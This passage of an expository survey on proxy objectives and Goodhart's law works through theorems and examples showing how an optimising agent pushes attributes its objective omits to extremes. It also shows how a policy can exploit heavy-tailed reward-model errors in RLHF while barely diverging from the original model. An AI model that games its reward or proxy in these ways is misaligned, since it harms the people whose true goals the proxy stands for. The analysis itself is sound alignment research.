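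The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the harm grows as the bound falls. Suppose the clinic has a million pounds, weights nursing and medicines equally, and uses an agent whose proxy counts only nursing. The loss is 6.2 if the agent must leave at least one pound for medicines and 8.5 if it must leave at least a penny, so making the bound a hundred times lower adds 2.3. In the warehouse, by contrast, lowering the bound from −3 to −5 adds 128.

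### The recommender's constraint

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the content recommender to illustrate Theorem 2, but it does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires C to rise with every attribute at every level, and the example's sum of squares does so only while levels are non-negative. In the caption to their plots, however, they write that true utility eventually falls "because this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2".

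If no level can fall below zero, the proof of Theorem 1 still works, and diversity and well-being end at zero.

If levels can be negative, the conclusion of Theorem 1 fails. Even if well-being could fall to −5, the agent would leave it at 0, because a level of −5 would use 25 units of budget that could go to revenue and engagement. The conclusion of Theorem 2 also fails. All feasible states lie inside a ball of radius 10, so every acceptable set is compact, but true utility ends at 14.14 however low the bounds are. True utility does fall in the plots, because the floors are at zero, as in Theorem 1, and because its starting value was already above 14.14.

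A small change to the constraint allows unlimited harm. Suppose a positive level s uses s + s² units of the resource, and a level of −s frees s units. This constraint meets the conditions of Proposition 1. With revenue and engagement in the proxy, true utility now ends at 13.2 if the floor for the other two attributes is 0, at −5.5 if it is −10, and at −176.5 if it is −100.

Which constraint is more realistic depends on whether making a bad situation worse still gives the agent something it can use. Harm can be unlimited only if it always does. A feed that makes its users lonelier may hold more of their attention for a while, but if they eventually leave, revenue falls, so an agent that maximises revenue has a reason to stop before that point.

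### Proxies that count everything

Listing every attribute doesn't rule out the same outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) build on this model but study proxies that increase with every attribute the principal cares about and differ from true utility only in how they trade one attribute against another. They assume a bounded feasible set, so the harm is bounded too. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any level η below the best achievable utility, they prove that some such proxy leads to a true utility of η or less if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad.

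In the warehouse example, even a small error in the proxy can cause severe harm. Suppose both attributes have a lower bound of −3 and the proxy is 0.51x + 0.49y. True utility is symmetric in dispatch and maintenance, and the proxy weights them almost equally. But the proxy has no diminishing returns, so each unit moved from maintenance to dispatch still adds 0.02 to it. The agent therefore moves everything it can and ends at (3, −3), with a true utility of −20.1. It reached the same point when its proxy left maintenance out.

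Counting both attributes does give the principal some protection, because no proxy that increases with both can lead to the worst feasible state, (−3, −3), where true utility is −40.2. Theorem 2 also covers every incomplete proxy, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one complete proxy is harmful, and they don't estimate how often training would produce one.

### What the reviewers objected to

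Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented their paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One of the paper's four reviewers restated the theorems in ordinary language to show how little they contained. In that version, Theorem 1 is the observation that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in other directions, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. Theorem 2 is close to a tautology about whether one can travel arbitrarily far without an arbitrarily large loss. The reviewer thought the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and was unsure whether having results that reduced to simple intuitions counted for or against the paper.

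The reviewer also suspected that the results might be only distorted versions of a simpler case with linear utility and a convex feasible region, but guessed that this was not quite true. It is true for Proposition 1, because measuring each attribute by the utility it contributes makes U a simple sum and the constraint convex. The reviewer asked for this simpler case and raised the paper's score to 7 when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to include it. The published recommender example has linear utility and a convex constraint, but it breaks the assumption of strict increase.

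Another reviewer called it unjustified to assume that true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Economists commonly make this assumption, but it has exceptions, such as the temperature of a greenhouse. Much of the objection doesn't affect the proofs, however. Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility, and the argument from compactness to harm doesn't require U to increase. It needs only the proxy to rise with the attributes it counts and the constraint to rise with the attribute the proxy omits. If heating uses fuel, an agent whose proxy omits temperature will let the greenhouse freeze, even though the growers don't want it as hot as possible. The recommender example shows that the important monotonicity condition is the one on the constraint.

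The same reviewer thought it obvious that a user could lose a great deal when the objective leaves out attributes that affect utility, and that examples would be easy to construct. Such examples are easy to construct, but Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy. Under its conditions, a designer cannot fix the problem by choosing a different subset of attributes if the omitted ones can fall far enough.

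A reviewer raised a more basic objection, "fundamentally" disagreeing with the set-up. The reviewer doubted that a fixed list of real numbers, mapped to a single value, could represent human preferences. For broad tasks, people use qualitative standards, partial orderings and several objectives at once. But the model needs less than it appears to. Neth shows that compactness survives any change in the zero point or unit of utility, so the model doesn't require a uniquely correct scale. The forward proof doesn't even need numbers for true utility, because it uses U only to pick out the acceptable states. If a principal can say only which states she would tolerate, and the feasible ones among them form a compact set, the five steps still work, and a low enough bound on an omitted attribute guarantees that the agent eventually leaves that set. However, attribute levels must still be real numbers,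 and some things people care about may not come in amounts.

This reviewer also objected that the model assumes an AI system that can do any task, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test them. But the proof requires only that the agent can trade an omitted attribute for one the objective includes, which a program that schedules a single oven can do. Testing would help if it happened to reveal the omitted attribute before the agent had changed it very much.

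After weighing four reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, the meta-reviewer concluded that its technical contribution outweighed both the doubts about applicability and the philosophical objection, and welcomed work that formalises "accepted lore". This lore includes Russell's remark that optimisation often sets omitted variables to extreme values. The paper gives checkable conditions under which this happens. A designer can prevent unlimited harm by setting a lower limit on the omitted attribute, ensuring that lowering it frees nothing useful, or using a proxy that stops rising.

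The threshold B also determines how high the floor must be. To keep true utility in the warehouse above −20, the owner has to keep maintenance above −2.99. If the owner will accept true utility as low as −200, maintenance only has to stay above −5.30. But calculating these figures requires knowing U and C, and a principal who knew both would have little reason to use an incomplete proxy. Compactness also excludes any true utility that has a worst possible value, which is one of Neth's reasons for proposing other conditions.

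## Weaker conditions under which a proxy does harm

A proxy can leave the principal worse off without doing unlimited harm. Neth argues that compactness, the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2, is the wrong test for such limited harm. He proposes two other conditions, which assume less about how precisely anyone can measure value.

His main example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither level can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is

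2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the last. The best feasible state divides the resource equally, so both levels are log₂ 10, or 3.32, and true utility is 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, the agent ends with x at log₂ 19, or 4.25, and y at 0, for a true utility of 4.25.

### Two objections to compactness

The example satisfies compactness, but whether the principal loses depends on where she starts. She loses 1.75 if she starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but gains 0.25 if she starts at (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and here the floor at zero prevents that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote that "we can guarantee that as optimization progresses, eventually overoptimization occurs". An agent that moves in a straight line from (2, 2) to the proxy's best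 state is a counterexample, because true utility rises slowly along the whole path.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good. The set of feasible states is unbounded, and so not compact, because lowering an attribute never makes a state infeasible. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) instead of x + y. This function ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1, so compactness fails. The best state and the proxy's end state do not change, and the principal still loses if she starts at (3, 3).

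This second objection does not affect Theorem 2 as an account of unlimited harm, which is impossible when utility has a minimum. But the objection does show that compactness cannot be a general test for whether a proxy is harmful.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, an agent that converges on the best proxy score takes every omitted attribute to its lower bound, so its end state cannot maximise the principal's true utility.

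Neth motivates Minimal Balance by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed resource. A reasonable settlement would give something to at least one party that the proxy ignores. This is only a heuristic, because a principal has no duty to be fair to her attributes. For the farmer whose best plan was to plant all 100 hectares with one crop, Minimal Balance fails if the proxy omits the other crop, and the omission does no harm.

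Neither Minimal Balance nor compactness implies the other. The bounded utility function above satisfies Minimal Balance but not compactness. For the reverse case, Neth changes the constraint to 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and true utility to x + 2y, and the proxy omits x. Compactness holds, but increasing x uses up so much of the constraint, and y adds so much utility, that the best state has x at 0. Optimizing the proxy leads to the same state.

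Minimal Balance doesn't imply that the agent makes things worse than they were. For that, Neth defines *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted attribute k meets two requirements:

- k is above its lower bound in the starting state s₀;
- U(s₀) > U(s) for every feasible state s in which k is at its lower bound.

By Theorem 1, k is at its lower bound in the agent's end state, so the end state is worse than the starting state. In the example, the best feasible state without beauty has a true utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds whenever the starting state has a higher true utility.

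The argument is short because Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion. The condition's advantage is that a principal can judge whether it holds without writing down her utility function. She only has to ask whether any feasible gain elsewhere would make up for losing all of k.

### How much the conditions assume about value

Compactness depends on more than the ranking of states, because rescaling a utility function can remove compactness while preserving the ranking, as the bounded function shows. Actual Balance is unaffected by any such rescaling, and Neth notes that the ranking may be incomplete. In fact, the condition uses only comparisons with the starting state. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, so it doesn't even require a ranking.

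Measuring the size of a loss requires more than showing that one occurred. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the proxy's end state. His *actual proxy loss* is the same as the status-quo loss.

| Starting state | True utility at the start | Actual loss | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −0.25 | 2.40 |

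Minimal Balance makes ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes actual loss positive. The size of the loss depends on the utility scale. With the bounded utility function, the actual loss from (3, 3) is still positive, but it is about 0.012 instead of 1.75.

Neth concludes that finding and maximising true utility is better than maximising the proxy if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal loss. But a principal can also do nothing. At (3, 3), doing nothing leaves her with 6, so she should give up at most 0.64 to reach 6.64. At (2, 2), where the proxy is better than doing nothing, she should give up to 2.40 to find and maximise true utility.

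### When Actual Balance is false

Actual Balance fails when the starting state is poor, as at (2, 2). This matters because people often bring in an optimiser when they are unhappy with how things are. The condition also fails if every omitted attribute is already at its lower bound, or if gains in the counted attributes can compensate for losing any one of the omitted ones.

An incomplete proxy can still do harm when no omitted attribute satisfies Actual Balance. In the content recommender, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose every level starts at 4, for a true utility of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue. Reducing well-being alone to 0 and dividing the resource equally among the other three attributes would raise true utility to 17.32. The same is true of reducing diversity or engagement alone, so no omitted attribute satisfies the condition. But the agent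 reduces all three to 0 to maximize revenue, and true utility falls to 10.

A weaker condition covers this case, requiring only that the starting state be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds at once. With revenue as the only counted attribute, the best such state is worth 10. Theorem 1 then gives the same conclusion as before. A designer who considers omitted attributes one at a time could decide that each is expendable and miss the harm of losing them all.

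### The long run and the short run

These results describe where the agent ends up but give little information about how true utility changes on the way. For example, an agent that starts at (3, 3), where it has used 16 of the 20 units of resource, first uses the spare units to increase happiness and then takes resources from beauty.

| Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
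| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

When happiness reaches 4, the agent has 94 per cent of the highest possible proxy score and the principal is no worse off than at the start, so the whole net loss comes with the last 6 per cent. Under the theorem, an agent could also let beauty fall to 0 first, which would lower true utility to 3 before it recovers to 4.25. The principal can therefore be better or worse off in the short run than the long-run result suggests.

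Neth thinks it would be foolish to rely on never reaching the long run. He adds that developers often train AI systems under strong optimisation pressure, which makes proxy failure more likely, and that wide deployment makes such failure more harmful.

### Two meanings of a limited budget

Theorem 1 requires that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the agent can use, which a limited budget alone does not guarantee. The model can represent some kinds of waste. In the state (2, 2), for instance, the agent uses only 8 of the 20 units, so it could raise both attributes. But once the agent has used the whole budget, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

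This excludes attributes that help to produce each other. In an invented example, a depot has ten staff hours a day and spends m of them maintaining its forklifts. Well-kept forklifts work faster, so each remaining hour moves m parcels, for a daily total of m(10 − m). An agent whose proxy counts only parcels chooses five hours of maintenance rather than none, and moves 25 parcels. If the owner also values each hour of maintenance as much as four parcels, the best choice is seven hours, which gives a true utility of 49, compared with 45 for the agent's choice. Leaving maintenance out of the proxy therefore lowers true utility, but the limit on hours doesn't by itself push maintenance to its minimum.

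### A dilemma for applied decision theory

Under decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but someone has to choose the function. Neth argues that a broad function could reflect everything that matters, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. In his view, a narrow one, such as income or citation counts, is usable but becomes harmful if people maximise it for long enough. He applies this argument to cost-benefit analysis, policies that aim only at GDP, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often uses metrics to compare options.

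One reply is that nobody needs to choose a utility function, only to obey certain axioms, such as transitivity. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. Neth answers that an agent maximising a disastrous proxy also obeys them, because the axioms make preferences coherent but not necessarily good. He compares this with Nelson Goodman's objection that formal theories of induction give sensible answers only after someone has chosen suitable predicates.

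The dilemma is strongest for an agent that searches all feasible states for the best score. A council that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose among three bridge designs considers only those three, and they may all lie in the range where the score and true utility rise together, as they did up to 3.58 in the example. Neth allows that proxies may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard. But knowing how hard is too hard remains difficult, and his proposal to stop when things get worse depends on someone noticing in time.

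### When the proxy is noisy

In these models, the proxy is an exact function of the attributes it counts. Real measurements also contain errors, and selecting the highest scores tends to select the largest errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), based on work with Thomas Kwa, discusses this problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

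In the model, each option has a true utility V and a proxy score V + X, where X is a random error independent of V. The agent picks at random among the options with a proxy score of at least t, and a higher t represents stronger optimisation. The model has no resource constraint.

The outcome depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a made-up example, a funder receives grant proposals, half worth 10 and half worth nothing. The scoring errors average 2 and follow either a power law, where the chance of an error of at least x is 1/x² (for x of 1 or more), or an exponential distribution, where it is e^(−x/2).

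| Cut-off score | Average value of passing proposals, power-law errors | Average value of passing proposals, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.92 | 9.93 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 9.93 |
| 100 | 5.52 | 9.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.05 | 9.93 |

With power-law errors and a cut-off of 100, a worthless proposal needs an error of at least 100 to pass, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. A good one needs an error of at least 90, which has a chance of 1 in 8,100. These chances are so close that passing is only weak evidence of quality. With exponential errors, good proposals are about 148 times as likely to pass as worthless ones, however high the cut-off. Normally distributed errors are better still, because this ratio grows as the cut-off rises.

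Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V and X are independent, X meets a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailedness, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail and a finite mean. Then, as t rises, the expected value of V among the selected options returns to its average over the whole pool. If instead the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, this expected value grows without limit.

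"Catastrophic" here means that selection ends up no better than choosing at random. If the error is independent, selection can't make the expected value lower than random choice would, because a better option always has at least as high a chance of passing. A proxy that omits an attribute can do worse than random choice, as it did from (3, 3).

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selectively one can safely choose options using a proxy. If the proxy's errors follow a power law and its correlation with the goal is 0.99 across the whole pool, the paper suggests keeping at least the top 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors and the same 0.99 correlation, the paper's approximation allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion.

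### Heavy tails in language-model training

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Developers usually add a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, hoping to keep the trained model's answers within the range where the reward model is reliable.

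If scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small penalty for diverging from that model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but, with probability c/t, produces an answer that scores above t, which adds at least about c to the average. Suppose c is 10 and the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³. The divergence is then about 0.15 when t is 1,000 and 0.0003 when t is a million. If the original probability were e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the score and true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original model gains almost no true utility.

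Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so larger errors could exist. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

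### When errors depend on true utility

Earlier experiments found that optimising small reward models too hard reduced true performance, which shouldn't happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on true utility.

They show that such dependence can make selection fail even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. In their example, true utility, V, has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for options with V below −1 or above 1, and has normal errors with a variance of 4 for the mediocre options in between. At high cut-offs, nearly all the options that pass are mediocre ones with large errors. They give the limit of expected utility as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the smallest errors to pass,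 but their point still holds, since selection stops improving true utility even though V has no upper limit.

Dependence between the proxy's error and the goal can also make selection on the proxy worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. Stronger selection then lowers the expected goal without limit.

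In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied two kinds of dependence between the goal and the proxy's error. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for high proxy scores keeps raising the goal. In the second case, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Selection then drives the expected goal towards 0. With one choice of parameters, options with proxy scores above 30 have an average goal value of about 0.001. The expected goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a lighter tail is not necessarily safer when errors depend on the goal.

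A resource constraint creates dependence of this kind. In Neth's example, the proxy is x and true utility is x + y, so the error is −y, which is never above zero and has no upper tail. But once the resource is fully used, the agent can raise x only by lowering y, and beyond x = 3.32 each further increase lowers true utility. Checking the errors for heavy tails would not reveal this harm.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation turns harmful, because the true goal can't be written down and the distribution of errors therefore can't be determined. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems, and that active harm is a plausible default without one. The uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make harm the default. The theorems cited in the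 paper cover particular families of distributions, and none shows which family describes the errors of a real AI system.

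## From one choice to many: attribute levels that depend on the state

In the one-shot models, only the state the agent ends up in counts. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model follows a path of states, but the principal gets no utility along the way, so a hundred good years before a decline make no difference to the result.

In the model, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Hadfield-Menell writes in his thesis that "we do not model the dynamics of the world", and uses the lower bounds to represent outside reactions, such as users changing their behaviour. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gave the example of a growing tree. An agent told to keep its height constant would have to keep cutting it. Another reviewer thought the setting "too restricted to apply directly to any real RL [reinforcement learning] problem".

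Repeated choices alone do not fix this. Hadfield-Menell's thesis also models a person who orders a robot to take one of several actions at each step, choosing well but not perfectly. The robot infers the person's preferences from past orders and takes the action it estimates is best. If its model omits features that the person cares about, the robot overrides orders too often, and in simulation it still did so after 100 steps. A robot whose model included irrelevant features also lost utility at step 10, but that loss had disappeared by step 100.

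The steps in this model are independent, so each new set of actions comes from the same distribution whatever the robot did before. An omission can do harm at every step, but neglect at one step doesn't make later options worse. Neglect can have that effect only if the agent's actions change the state, as they do in a Markov decision process.

### From levels to totals

Suppose every state s has a level φᵢ(s) of each attribute i, just as the village stream was running or dry depending on the well. Let the true reward in a state be the weighted sum of these levels, with true weights wᵢ. The true return of a policy π is then

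E[Σₜ γ^t Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(sₜ)] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γ^t φᵢ(sₜ)] = Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ(π)

where μᵢ(π) is the policy's total for attribute i. The only step is to change the order of the sums. The return is therefore the same weighted sum as the reward, with totals in place of levels. If levels also depend on the action, as the water did, the derivation is the same.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the use of these totals to Abbeel and Ng, who in 2004 proposed training a learner to match the totals of an expert's behaviour. Several policies can have the same totals, which makes it difficult to copy one particular policy. This does not matter to the principal here, because policies with equal totals have equal true returns.

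### The polytope of attribute totals

The sequential counterpart of the resource constraint is the set of totals that some policy achieves. To find it, let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. These numbers make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. For every state s′ they satisfy

Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side counts discounted visits to s′. The right side adds the starts in s′ to the arrivals from a state one step earlier. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this equation the discounted flow-conservation constraint.

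The rest takes three steps.

1. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations comes from a policy. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions. In states it never visits, it can do anything.
2. The equations are linear, and adding them up over all states shows that the entries of x sum to 1/(1 − γ). The possible x therefore form a *convex polytope*, a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube, that contains the straight line between any two of its points.
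3. Each attribute total is a linear function of x, since μᵢ = Σₛ,ₐ φᵢ(s) x(s, a). A linear map turns a convex polytope into another convex polytope, so the reachable totals form one too.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) states this result for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the version for long-run averages. The return is linear on the polytope, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the occupancy polytope are exactly the deterministic policies.

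For the village well, with γ = 0.9 and a full well at the start, the polytope is a triangle. The table gives its corners with the original pump, and the new position of the one corner that the stronger pump moves.

| Policy | Water total | Stream total | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump gently | 60 | 10 | 110 |
| Alternate hard pumping and rest | 52.6 | 5.3 | 78.9 |
| Always pump hard, original pump | 37 | 1 | 42 |
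| Always pump hard, stronger pump | 82 | 1 | 87 |

With the original pump, the corner with the most water also has the most stream, so maximizing a proxy that counts only water leads to the villagers' best policy. The stronger pump changes only the shape of the polytope, moving one corner from (37, 1) to (82, 1). The proxy and the villagers' values stay the same, but maximizing the proxy now leads to the moved corner.

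Points inside the triangle belong to policies that randomise. Suppose the agent with the stronger pump tosses a coin on the first morning to decide whether to pump gently for ever or hard for ever. Its totals are halfway between the two corners, at (71, 5.5). Averaging the two occupancy measures gives 5 discounted days of gentle pumping from a full well and 0.5 of hard pumping from a full well. By the rule in step 1, the agent can get the same totals without the coin by pumping hard on each full morning with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, and always pumping hard from a low well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) gives the general result that any such mixture of policies has an equivalent policy that randomises step by step.

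Wrong weights have the same abrupt effect here as with the farmer's two crops. If the proxy values a day of running stream at c units of water, gentle pumping scores 60 + 10c and hard pumping scores 82 + c with the stronger pump. The agent pumps gently if c is above 22/9, or about 2.44. The true value is 5, so a designer can understate it by half without harm, but at a slightly lower weight the villagers lose the full 23. Alternating is not the best policy under any positive weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a designer using linear weights can ignore policies that are not optimal under any weighting.

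The weighted sum can express nonlinear preferences about the state, because any function of the state can be an attribute. For example, a principal who cares about the square root of the stream's flow can make that an attribute. But she can't express a nonlinear preference about the totals, such as wanting two villages to receive similar amounts of water over the year. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies these more general objectives, which are curved functions on the same polytope.

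### Which one-shot results still hold

The polytope replaces the resource constraint, but its limits come from how the world moves from state to state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a problem with three states, one of them highly rewarding. After each visit to that state, the agent has to pass through another that it leaves with only a small probability per step, so the scarce resource is time rather than glass, money or floor space. If the probability of leaving is 1/15, the agent can spend at most one step in seventeen in the rewarding state, however much the principal values it.

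An omitted attribute still has no weight in the agent's choice. If one corner of the polytope has a slightly higher proxy return than another, the agent chooses it regardless of the omitted attributes' totals. But two conclusions of the one-shot model no longer follow.

Harm is bounded in a finite MDP with a fixed discount factor. If attribute levels lie between 0 and 1, each attribute's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most the sum of the absolute weights divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, an attribute with weight 1 can contribute at most 10. Attributes can't keep falling as they could in Theorem 2, because each has a lowest level among the finitely many states. As γ approaches 1, the bound on the discounted loss grows without limit, but the loss per step stays bounded.

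An omitted attribute also need not fall to its minimum. Theorem 1 requires a policy that lowers the omitted attribute in exchange for more of a counted one, and such a policy may not exist. This is why the stream kept running with the original pump. In other cases, several policies may tie for the best proxy return, and the omitted total then depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

### A stock that needs upkeep

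The next example, also invented, has an attribute that wears out. An agent manages a wooded estate and has one unit of labour a year. It can spend this on cutting firewood, a, or on maintaining the footpaths, whose condition is a stock k. A fifth of the stock decays each year, and labour replaces it:

next year's stock = 0.8k + upkeep

The stock starts at 5, the level that full upkeep sustains, since 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. The owner's true reward each year is a + k. The proxy counts only firewood, so the agent cuts wood every year, and the stock falls to 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on. Returns in the table are undiscounted sums over the horizon.

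| Horizon in years | Best true return | True return under the proxy | Regret | Stock in the final year under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 51 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 501 | 125 | 376 | 0.00 |

A unit of upkeep adds 1 to the stock next year, 0.8 the year after and 0.64 the year after that. Upkeep in the final year is useless because the stock rises only after the horizon ends. One year earlier, a unit of upkeep adds exactly as much as a unit of firewood. With two years left after the present one, it adds 1.8, and the agent's choice starts to leave the owner worse off. With a long future ahead, it adds almost 5, so each year of neglect leaves her worse off by nearly 4. Over ten years, her best plan is eight years of upkeep and then two of cutting wood.

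An owner who tested the agent for two years would find nothing wrong, because its true return over that period would be as high as any policy could achieve, even though the paths would already be deteriorating. In a one-shot problem, an evaluator who knows true utility can see the damage from the outcome, but here she would also have to know what the present stock is worth in later years.

The agent's behaviour in this example doesn't depend on how it discounts. Cutting wood is best for the proxy at every horizon, because neglected paths never reduce the amount of firewood. The owner's own discount factor does affect how much she loses. Moving one unit of labour from paths to firewood lowers the discounted total of the stock by

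γ + 0.8γ² + 0.64γ³ + … = γ/(1 − 0.8γ)

This is the slope of the reachable set of totals, which here is a straight line. The slope is 0.83 at γ = 0.5, 3.21 at γ = 0.9 and 4.76 at γ = 0.99. If the owner's γ is below 5/9 (about 0.56), she would rather have the firewood, and the omission does her no harm. At 0.9 her discounted regret is 22.1, and at 0.99 it is 376.

An agent can do the same damage with a complete reward and the wrong discount factor. Suppose the designer gives it the reward a + k but sets γ to 0.5, while the owner cares equally about each of the next hundred years. The agent then values a unit of upkeep at 0.83 and a unit of firewood at 1, so it cuts wood every year. The owner loses 376, the same as if the objective had left out the paths.

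### When the agent needs the stock

Now suppose the woodcutters haul their timber along the footpaths, so output is effort times stock. The proxy still counts only firewood, but worse paths now reduce output. If the agent always spends a share e of its labour on cutting, the stock settles at 5(1 − e) and yearly output at 5e(1 − e). Among such constant splits, an agent that maximizes long-run average firewood output chooses e = ½. The stock then settles at 2.5, output is 1.25 a year, and the true reward is 3.75 a year.

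The omitted attribute therefore stays at half its highest level, rather than falling to zero as Theorem 1 would suggest. The agent maintains the paths for hauling and ignores the owner's enjoyment of them. The owner would still prefer 5 a year, which she gets when all the labour goes into the paths. No policy does better in the long run, because each unit of labour moved to cutting eventually reduces the stock by 5 units and brings in no more firewood than the current stock, which never exceeds 5.

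Restricting the agent to constant splits slightly lowers the true reward it can achieve. An agent that alternates between a year of upkeep and a year of cutting averages 1.39 units of firewood, more than the constant split yields. The stock still averages 2.5, so the true reward rises to 3.89.

How well the agent looks after the paths depends on how much it values future firewood. If it starts with a stock of 5 and picks one constant split, its discounted output is

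5e(1 − e)/(1 − γ) + 5e²/(1 − 0.8γ)

The next table gives the split that maximises this for several discount factors, and the long-run result for the owner.

| Agent's discount factor | Share of labour spent cutting | Long-run stock | Long-run true reward per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 2.37 | 3.62 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 |

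With a discount factor of 5/6 or less, the agent does no upkeep. It harvests 5 units of firewood in the first year, 4 in the second and so on, until there are no usable paths and no firewood. Greater foresight protects the omitted attribute here, although it made no difference when firewood didn't depend on the paths. To predict whether a longer planning horizon will help, a designer has to know whether the omitted attribute contributes to the proxy.

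Models of depletable resources show the same pattern. *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (2024) describes an agent that strongly prefers to be full and has no preference about how much food is left. The food supply shrinks when the agent eats and grows when it doesn't. By planning three steps ahead, the agent can anticipate shortages and avoid the greedy eating that could lead to starvation. The remaining food is an omitted attribute, and the agent preserves it only as a source of later meals.

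An agent that plans ahead may still deplete a resource that grows slowly. In a hypothetical fishery, each fish left in the water becomes 1.05 fish by next year. If an agent counts only its catch and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, leaving a fish is worth 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 of a fish now, so it catches everything at once. At γ = 0.99, leaving a fish is worth about 1.04 fish now, so the agent waits as long as the stock keeps growing at that rate.

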